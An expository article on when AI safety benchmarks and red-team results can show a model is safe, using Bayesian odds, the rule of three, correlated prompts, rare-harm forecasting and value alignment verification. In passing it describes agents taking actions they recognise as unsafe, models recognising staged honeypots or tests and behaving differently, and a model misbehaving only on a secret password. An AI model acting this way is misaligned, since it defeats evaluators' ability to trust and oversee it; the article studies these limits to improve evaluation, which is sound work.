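# When safety benchmarks are necessary or sufficient to show that an AI model is safe

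## What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean for a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that developers, governments and outside researchers use to test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe in some respect. The models are mostly large language models, programs that generate text and can also operate other software they are connected to. One benchmark gives the model several hundred requests for help with crimes and counts the refusals. Another gives the model access to a practice computer network and counts the break-ins. AI companies publish the scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. A score describes what happened on the tasks, but people want to use it to conclude that the model is safe, which is a much broader claim. How far the score supports that claim depends on two questions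 that are easy to confuse: whether a safe model would have to pass, and whether an unsafe one could also pass.

Learning to drive illustrates the terms these questions need. The theory exam is a benchmark, a set of questions marked from a key. Its pass mark, say 43 right answers out of 50, turns the score into a decision. "Stops at red lights when sober, by day and by night" is a safety property, a stated fact about the driver and the conditions under which it should hold. Being able to drive at 180 kilometres an hour is a capability, while doing so whenever the road is empty is a propensity.

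AI evaluators separate capability from propensity in much the same way. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, describes capability evaluations as tests of how well a model performs certain tasks, and propensity evaluations as tests of how likely it is to behave in certain ways. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that most people have plenty of dangerous capabilities, but social norms and incentives keep them from using them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews tests of agents, which are models that act through software, and reports that in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. This finding comes from the benchmarks' own developers, and the reviewers did not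 check it independently. An agent that behaves this way could do well on a test of what it knows about safe conduct and still act unsafely.

People who call a model safe often don't specify which safety property they mean. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on an AI safety forum, compares the model with a metal rod. Engineers can test whether a rod holds a certain load, over a certain time, within a range of temperatures, but they can't test a rod that is only called "safe". Benchmark designers also leave this out. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) covers 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents and finds that most never state the requirements they test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and object that the field conflates resistance to specific prompts with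 safety in general.

From here on, "safe" therefore means "has the stated property", and "unsafe" means "lacks the stated property". "Pass" means the result that favours safety, so the model passes the practice network test if it does not break in.

### Detection and false alarms

Suppose the same test is run on many models, some safe and some unsafe. Two percentages describe how well the test separates the safe models from the unsafe ones. The detection rate is the share of unsafe models that fail, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe models that fail.

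A safety benchmark is necessary if every safe model passes it. Any model that fails is therefore unsafe, and the false alarm rate (the share of safe models that fail) is zero. A benchmark is sufficient if only safe models pass it. Any model that passes is therefore safe, and the detection rate (the share of unsafe models that fail) is 100%.

A test can be necessary or sufficient for safety and still be useless. A test that every model passes never fails a safe one, so passing it is necessary for safety, or for any other property. A test that no model can pass never lets an unsafe one through, so passing it is trivially sufficient. A similar problem arises in benchmarks that ask a model to judge others. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and marks each one safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that always answering "unsafe" catches every unsafe record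 but wrongly flags every safe one. This strategy still earns 0.690 on F1, a common score that gives no credit for safe records marked as safe, and outranks five of the 21 real models in the comparison. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of record, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Raising the pass mark usually brings a benchmark closer to being sufficient but further from being necessary, and lowering it does the opposite. If designers require 99 refusals in 100 instead of 90, more unsafe models fail, but so do more safe models that occasionally fail to refuse.

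Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this point to red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to draw harmful output from it. If a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model reduces the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure reduces the odds by only a third, although it is just as good at breaking unsafe models. Kaur chose these figures for illustration, but is criticizing a real practice. A published attack success rate gives only one of the two numbers, and readers need both to judge how much a pass lowers the odds that a model is unsafe.

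### What a pass is worth

Real tests seldom reach zero false alarms or 100% detection. What they have are degrees of necessity and sufficiency, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns those degrees into a conclusion. In its simplest form it reads:

odds of "unsafe" after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the model is unsafe than if it is safe. With detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the ratio is *d* / *f* for a fail and (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*) for a pass.

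Suppose a test detects 60% of unsafe models and raises false alarms on 5% of safe ones. An unsafe model is then 12 times as likely to fail as a safe one (0.60 / 0.05), and about 0.42 times as likely to pass (0.40 / 0.95). We can apply this test to two groups of 1,000 models, one in which 20% are unsafe and one in which 2% are.

| Out of 1,000 models | 20% unsafe | 2% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that fail | 120 | 12 |
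| Unsafe models that pass | 80 | 8 |
| Safe models that fail | 40 | 49 |
| Safe models that pass | 760 | 931 |
| Share of passing models that are safe | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Share of failing models that are unsafe | 75% | 19.7% |

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 0.42 in both worlds. The 99.1% is higher because only 2% of models in that world are unsafe to begin with, so a company could have claimed a 98% chance that its model was safe without running the test. A fail is also less conclusive in that world, because 49 of the 61 failing models are safe and failed by chance.

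The example also suggests that a designer should focus mainly on the detection rate to make a pass more informative, and on the false alarm rate to make a fail more informative. In the first world, cutting false alarms from 5% to zero would make a fail conclusive, but it would raise the share of passing models that are safe only from 90.5% to 90.9%. Raising detection from 60% to 95% instead would lift that share to 98.7%.

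Nobody has counted what share of models lack a given property, so readers usually have to judge the starting odds for themselves, and two honest readers can differ by a factor of ten. This is a reason to publish the two error rates and let readers supply their own odds.

If unsafe models fail a test more often than safe ones, a pass is some evidence of safety, however slight. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* applies Carl Sagan's line that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to red teams that find nothing. The line is right as a warning that such a result doesn't prove safety, but it is wrong if taken literally. A commenter on the forum post made this argument about GPT-4, an OpenAI model that the research group ARC had tried and failed to provoke into dangerous behaviour. The commenter reasoned that the easier it was to turn the model into something dangerous, the more likely ARC was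 to have succeeded.

### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

Many safety properties require that a model never do something, such as give working instructions for a nerve agent, regardless of the wording or the user. A claim that a model has such a property covers more situations than anyone can list. A single transcript in which the model gives the instructions refutes the claim, but ten thousand refusals don't prove it, because a wording that nobody has tried might still work. The same is true of a claim that a model "cannot" do something, because it covers every way of trying.

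Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, build their case on this asymmetry. A model that completes a task certainly has the capability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been asked in the wrong way. Their example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises the work. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5% result had therefore understated what the model could do by a factor of twenty.

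Barnett and Thiergart find the same one-sidedness in "honeypots", staged situations in which a model could do harm and seemingly get away with it. A model that does the harm has shown bad intentions, but one that declines may either have good intentions or have recognised that the situation was staged.

The counterexample is valid only if it falls within the conditions that the property states and the grader has not mistaken a useless answer for a dangerous one. Kaur calculates that if a reproduced harmful output has a 1% chance of being a false positive, it multiplies the odds that the model can produce such output by 100. A clean run barely changes the odds that *some* method could draw the output from the model, because when such outputs are rare, a clean run is almost as likely whether or not such a method exists.

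Other properties are claims that something is possible, such as "can direct a suicidal user to a helpline". One success proves such a claim, and no number of failures quite disproves it. "Refuses at least 99 in 100 requests of this kind" is a claim about a rate. One bad answer does not refute it, and a clean run can count heavily in its favour. In one of Kaur's calculations, with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean run is stronger evidence than one bad answer. What a benchmark can prove therefore depends on whether the property is that the model never does something, can do it, or does it at least a given share of the time.

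### Four kinds of test

A test can be necessary, sufficient, both or neither. Political scientists use these four categories in process tracing, a method for explaining a single historical case by weighing evidence. Stephen Van Evera named the four kinds of test, and Andrew Bennett sorted them by necessity and sufficiency. The table applies the names to the hypothesis that a model is safe.

| Kind of test | Necessary | Sufficient | After a pass | After a fail |
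|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Safety somewhat more likely | Safety somewhat less likely |
| Hoop | Yes | No | Safety still possible | Safety ruled out |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Safety established | Safety somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Safety established | Safety ruled out |

Asking a model directly for nerve agent instructions is a hoop test of the claim that it never gives them. Refusing is necessary for the claim to be true but not sufficient, because the model may still comply with a cleverer request.

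Tests that are sufficient to show safety are harder to find. Suppose an attack requires stealing a password, and a model cannot steal one even at its best. Then the model cannot carry out the attack. A model that can steal passwords might still fail at other steps, so showing that a model cannot steal them is sufficient but not necessary to show that it cannot carry out the attack. The difficulty is establishing what the model can do at its best, as the GPT-4 Turbo result suggests.

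A test can be doubly decisive, meaning that passing it is both necessary and sufficient, when the property covers only what the test checks. For example, if the property is that a model refuses these exact fifty requests with all randomness switched off, running the requests shows whether the model has it.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, so failing one is a smoking gun for the opposite hypothesis. If a red team gets a model to produce even one set of working instructions for causing harm, that is sufficient to show that the model is unsafe. Finding none is necessary for the model to be safe, but not sufficient to show that it is.

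Political scientists have since become wary of calling any real test strictly necessary or sufficient, because clues get misread and some evidence is always out of reach. *2019 Addendum* (2019), a supplement to David Collier's article on process tracing, counts the use of Bayesian tools among the method's two main advances since 2011. In Bayesian terms, the four kinds of test are the corners of a square whose sides are the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and real tests fall somewhere inside. The test in the worked example, where a fail multiplies the odds by 12 and a pass multiplies them by only 0.42, falls between a straw in the wind and a hoop.

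### Three meanings of "necessary"

So far, "necessary" has meant that a model can't have the property without passing the benchmark. People who call a benchmark necessary often mean something else. They may mean that nobody could tell whether the model has the property without running the test, or that a law, a contract or a company's own policy forbids release until someone has run it.

The forum post about metal rods argued that a model is unsafe if it is released without a clear statement of what it is safe for and a check against a relevant standard. One commenter asked readers to picture the same rod in a car, first with a safety standard that the rod meets and then with no standard. The car is equally safe in both cases, but using the rod without a standard would be foolish because nobody would have good grounds for trusting it. The post's author came to accept a narrower title, roughly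 that people cannot *claim* a system is safe in some way unless it makes sense to claim that it is unsafe in that way. This narrower point is sound, but it concerns what people can know about a model, and an untested model may still be safe.

Permission can differ from both of the others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate their validity and reproducibility. A company that signs the code and skips this work breaks its commitment, but skipping it doesn't make the model more or less dangerous. A rule can also require a test that safe models often fail and from which nobody learns anything.

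People also confuse "necessary" with "sufficient." Another commenter argued that AI does not need safety standards because industries with standards still drift into disaster. The author replied that this shows standards are insufficient, which does not settle whether they are necessary.

"Sufficient" can likewise mean enough to prove that a model is safe or enough to permit its release. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the second meaning when it objects that no regulator would accept a product safety test run once, in one setting, and reduced to one pass rate. Evidence can be enough for permission without being proof. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as costly as a needless delay. That regulator should permit release once the evidence has reduced the odds of "unsafe" to 1 to 100.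 A pass on the test in the worked example multiplies the odds by 0.42, which falls far short of that threshold. A regulator who saw less at stake could reasonably accept the pass as sufficient.

### What the two sides disagree about

Some researchers argue that benchmarks show little about safety. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that evaluations can reveal what a model can do and, with far more effort than testers now make, could help to assess misuse by people. They deny that evaluations can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities or show that a system acting on its own has harmless aims, and they conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring safety. Surveys of the field have added evidence for this view. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed look only for risks that the designers had defined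 in advance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that different benchmarks rank models in contradictory orders. Two tests that rank the same models in opposite orders cannot both be ranking them by safety, so a benchmark's score may not measure what its name suggests.

Others hold that benchmarks can establish a limited set of claims, and that this set can be specified. Kaur accepts the critics' diagnoses but rejects the inference that benchmarks are nearly worthless. Given a harm rate, a number of trials and a standard of evidence, one can calculate in advance which claims a clean result would support. Kaur compares this to medicine, where thalidomide showed that a small trial without visible harm proves little, and researchers responded by working out how much a trial of a given size can prove. Official guidance takes a similar but less mathematical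 position. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that such tests cannot serve every purpose, but calls them a common instrument that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Barnett and Thiergart grant that a model which gets 60% of a question set right will do about as well on further questions from the same set. Kaur grants that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on harm in real use unless something ties those prompts to what real users will send. They disagree about which properties matter for the decision at hand. Barnett and Thiergart are considering a capable system that acts on its own and may behave differently once it recognises a test, and they want to show that it will never cause the harm in question. Kaur is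 considering harms that occur at some rate, and wants a bound on that rate.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about claims that use "never" or "cannot", at least where the range of situations is open-ended, while Kaur has the stronger argument about rates under stated conditions. The verdict on a benchmark therefore depends on the claim a company uses it to support. If a model gives no harmful answer in 520 independent attempts, Kaur's arithmetic supports the claim that its rate of harm on such attempts is probably below 0.6%. It does not support the claim that the model will not help anyone to build a weapon, and a larger benchmark of the same kind would not support that claim either.

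## How much a clean result proves when failures are rare

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a fraction *p* of the requests on some topic. A tester picks *n* of those requests at random and grades one answer to each. Each answer has a chance of 1 − *p* of being harmless. If the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of the next, the chance that all *n* answers are harmless is

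(1 − *p*)ⁿ

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a harmful answer. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 59.4%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 94.9%. The benchmark would almost certainly expose the first model but would probably miss the other two.

Testers don't know the harm rate *p*, so they set the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solve for *p*. This gives an upper bound on the harm rate with 95% confidence. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular disaster. For 520 prompts the exact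 bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For 99% confidence, testers replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the bound to 0.88%.

The bound means that a model with a harm rate above 0.57% would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this model has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on how likely each harm rate was before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations. Suppose one model passes 520 prompts and another passes 5,200. A company that plans around the upper bounds would treat the first model as ten times as harmful, although the only known difference is that its test was shorter.

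### The same limit in aircraft software

The argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates is older than language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied the same formula to programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

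Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much a test without failures proves. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must therefore first watch it run for a billion hours without failure. Similarly, after a model gives 520 clean answers on a benchmark, the chance that its next 520 will all be clean is about one half.

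Prior evidence can reduce the testing needed, but it has to be very strong. An observer who will test for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that the system will then run for a million hours without failing, must give it nearly those odds before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's record could justify such a belief. If all ten of a developer's earlier products met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. The remaining doubt, 1 in 12, is far larger than one in a billion.

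Language models are easier to test in one respect, which is that tests can be run quickly. Butler and Finelli conceded that 16 days of testing would be enough to reach their target for a system that receives one input a month and that engineers can test ten times a second. A developer can put many thousands of prompts to a language model in a day, but users send far more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people now query language models billions of times a day. At that volume, a harm rate of one in a million would produce thousands of harmful answers a day.

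### Where larger benchmarks stop helping

Kaur turned the argument into a method for deciding what a given benchmark could show. The method compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptable one *p*ₛ. A clean run multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

which is the likelihood ratio for a pass. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a clean run on 520 prompts multiplies its odds by 0.07, a fourteenfold cut. If it is 1 in 1,000 the factor is 0.77, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.97, which is almost no evidence at all.

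The formula also gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen strength of evidence. To multiply the odds by τ or less, the tester needs approximately −ln τ / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ) clean answers. The required number therefore grows tenfold whenever the harm becomes ten times rarer. Kaur's figures are:

| Aim of the clean run | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
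| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a model with that rate under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A suite of that size can meet all four aims in the first column, only the weakest in the second, and none in the other two, though a clean run still gives an upper bound of 1 in 701 in those last two columns.

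As the last column shows, if evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't even halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur recommends that evaluators in such cases rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is that rare, because the true rates are largely unmeasured.

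A tester can lower this limit by using more prompts or a stricter grader. With a million prompts, the limit would be about 1 in 720,000. If the grader also counts borderline answers as harmful, harmful answers become more common, so a run without any is more informative. The tester then has to show that models that give the worst answers also give borderline ones. Averaging or reweighting the original grades can't help, because it adds no information.

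Kaur also calculates when one harmful answer outweighs a clean run. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000, a single harmful answer in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model has the elevated rate by 1.54. A clean run divides those odds by 1.30, so the harmful answer is stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750, and the clean run is stronger when the rate is higher. With 100,000 prompts, they are equally strong when the elevated rate is about 1 in 144,000.

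When harm rates are high, as Kaur notes, a single harmful answer can be evidence for the acceptable rate over the elevated one. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a tester should expect about five harmful answers in 520 from the elevated-risk model and between two and three from the acceptable one. Seeing only one therefore cuts the odds of the elevated rate almost sevenfold, and a clean run cuts them further. This reasoning applies only to claims about rates, because a single harmful answer still refutes a claim that a model never gives one.

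### How the assumptions change the numbers

It is harder to distinguish a harm rate from half that rate than from a rate near zero. The table below shows how much this matters with 520 prompts. Each figure is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds that the harm rate is the elevated one.

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate is half: no harm | Acceptable rate is half: one harm | Acceptable rate is a hundredth: no harm | Acceptable rate is a hundredth: one harm |
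|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.57 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 95 |

For rare harms, the choice of comparison makes little difference to how much a clean run proves. A tester who compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a hundredth of that rate needs 2,325 clean answers to cut the odds tenfold, compared with 4,602 in Kaur's version. The limit for 100,000 prompts moves from about 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 143,000. Kaur's main conclusion still holds because a factor of two is small next to the shortfalls in the first table.

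The weight of a single failure changes much more. At 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer multiplies the odds by 60 instead of 1.54, and a clean run becomes the stronger evidence at about 1 in 220 instead of 1 in 750. The right comparison depends on the decision. Halving the failure rate suits a company that says its new model is twice as safe as the old one. A regulator who wants to know whether a model does something that an acceptable model practically never does should use the second comparison and take one failure far more seriously than Kaur's figures suggest.

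The harm rates are assumptions as well. Kaur took only the number of items from each of the eight suites and applied the same harm rates, based on published estimates, to all eight. With these rates, AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another when the higher rate is 1 in 100. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. If the higher rate were 8 in 100, half of the suites would have enough prompts. Kaur accepts that the exact percentages depend on these assumptions. The percentages also don't measure the quality of the suites, and not all of the suites count harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam.

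A test is supposed to find out a model's harm rate, but Kaur sometimes writes as though a company could look up the rate for each category of harm before testing. The first table is more useful if *p*ᵤ is the lowest rate that the company would consider unacceptable. To choose that number, the company has to decide how much harm to tolerate, but it doesn't have to measure the model first.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, which could gain if customers came to prefer expert attacks to fixed lists of prompts. The results for fixed lists follow from elementary probability and are easy to check, so the affiliation is more reason for caution about the next part of the paper, where the numbers are made up for illustration and favour expert attacks.

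### Why a whole red-team campaign counts as one trial

Red teamers read each reply and adjust the next attempt, rather than waiting for harmful answers to turn up at random. Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with two success rates, *q*₁ for campaigns against unsafe models and *q*₀ for campaigns against safe ones. When *n* independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

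With the 90% and 10% rates from the earlier example, one failed campaign cuts the odds ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would when the elevated harm rate is 1 in 1,000. Three failed campaigns cut them more than 700-fold. With rates of 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns cut the odds less than one does with rates of 90% and 10%. Nobody has measured these rates for a real red team. If they were 60% and 30%, one failed campaign would cut the odds only as much as about 1,100 clean prompts.

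In this formula, *n* is the number of campaigns, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Someone who counted each prompt as a trial would raise the ninefold reduction to the hundredth power and claim near-certainty from one failed campaign. A second trial requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

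Even fresh starts may not make campaigns independent. Suppose a method always works on 90% of unsafe models and never works on the other 10%, perhaps because those models resist that style of attack. Suppose it also always raises a false alarm on the same 10% of safe models. The first failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, but the next four add no evidence, because they were certain to fail once the first had. Under Kaur's formula, the five failures would cut the odds by a factor of 59,049. Failures by five teams using different methods would come closer to that reduction.

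The formula also needs the campaign's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. Testers can estimate the first rate by attacking a positive control, a model known to be unsafe. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for the second rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how strongly the failed campaign supports the conclusion that the tested model is acceptable.

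### Why related prompts count for less

Benchmark prompts aren't fully independent either. Designers often write a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse its neighbours. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a family are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The effective sample size is therefore

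*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1.1% on the failure rate, instead of 0.58%. If the correlation were 1, the benchmark would be equivalent to 52 independent prompts and the bound would be 5.8%.

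The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises against using the effective number in an exact confidence interval. A beta-binomial distribution is better because it models the variation between families directly. In this example it gives a bound of about 0.8%, so the correction overstates how much correlation weakens the result. Few evaluators publish the correlation, so readers usually can't make either calculation.

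Multiple responses to the same prompt also form a family. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted four of 328 prompts as producing a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. The rate of harmful responses is the one that matters to users, and nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

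*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Evan Miller's finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to cutting the sample to a ninth of its size.

### Forecasting rare harms from near misses

The limit on clean runs assumes that each prompt yields a single yes or no. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measure the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once may get harmful instructions on the five-hundredth attempt. Prompts that all drew refusals can therefore have different elicitation probabilities, and the highest of these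 contain information about prompts that nobody has tried.

The method ranks the test prompts by elicitation probability and keeps the top ten. In a set of 1,000, the highest probability is an estimate for the worst prompt that users would send in about 1,000 requests, and the tenth highest is an estimate for the worst in about 100. The method then converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many kinds of data the top scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 or 100,000 requests.

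To test this, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made straight-line forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the true probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

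Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A model could give real users the same information in many other words. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 points when no prompt in the test sample had made the model favour the bad option.

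About a third of the main forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The forecasts also came without margins of error, so a developer can't tell which ones to distrust. They rest on only ten prompts, so chance can easily skew them, and they assume that those ten already follow the pattern of the extremes. A model that misbehaved only on a secret password would produce no near misses to forecast from. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they sampled, which is still far short of the billions of requests that a popular model receives. They also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

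Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition is also difficult because it takes tens of thousands of answers to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues needed fewer answers because they used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then divided the weight of each answer by how much more likely the altered model was to write it than the original. For example, if harmful answers are a thousand times as common in the altered model, each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so 50 harmful answers in 500 would imply a true rate of 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition and generally produced matching estimates.

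Angell and colleagues also used plain repetition to show how much a single run can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Part of that rise could come from the grader, which was another language model. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. They acknowledge that such graders make mistakes and that their method requires access to the model's internal parameters.

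Small changes in wording had even larger effects. One request had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of drawing a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues still predicted the worst cases among unseen rewordings accurately from a sample of 30%. But they split the rewordings at random, so the sample probably included other versions of the same requests. A harder test would have been to predict the worst cases for requests with no versions in the sample.

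## When a finite test can settle a property

A model can pass any number of random prompts and still fail on one that nobody tried. A finite test can rule out such failures only if it covers every case or if something connects the untested cases to the tested ones. For example, two points on a graph are enough to predict all the others if we already know that the graph is a straight line, but not if it could have any shape.

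### A short test of a robot's values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a driving test for robots, a short list of questions that would show whether a robot shares a person's values. In their setting, a robot moves between states, such as squares on a map, and each state has features that the robot and the tester both know. The robot's reward for being in state *s* is a weighted sum of these features,

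*R*(*s*) = **w** · φ(*s*)

where φ(*s*) lists the features of the state and **w** lists how much each one matters to the robot. The robot is also rational, which means that it always picks an action leading to the highest total reward. It counts as aligned if every course of action that is best by its own weights is also best by the tester's.

The tester only needs to know whether the robot's weights lie in an acceptable set, not their exact values. To find this set, Brown and colleagues compare the action the tester considers best in each state with each action the tester considers worse. For each action, they add up the features the robot would expect to meet afterwards if it then followed the tester's best plan, counting later ones less. If the better action's total minus the worse action's total is **d**, the robot's weights **w** must satisfy **w** · **d** > 0. Any weights that satisfy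 all these inequalities are acceptable. Many of the inequalities follow from others, and removing them with linear programming leaves a much shorter test.

One example is an island map on which the tester awards 50 points for a green goal square and deducts 1 point for each white square and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot on this map. The first checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more white squares, and the second checks that it would rather cross white squares than water.

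### Why two answers can settle a third

Suppose a delivery robot's weights cover two features, minutes saved (*w*₁) and litres of fuel saved (*w*₂). Its owner wants it to prefer each of these routes to the usual one:

| Test | Route | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One minute slower, saves two litres | **w** · (−1, 2) > 0 |
| 2 | Two minutes faster, burns one more litre | **w** · (2, −1) > 0 |
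| 3 | One minute faster, saves one litre | **w** · (1, 1) > 0 |

The first condition is −*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ > 0 and the second is 2*w*₁ − *w*₂ > 0. Adding them gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0, which is the third. A robot that passes the first two tests must therefore pass the third, so the owner can leave the third test out.

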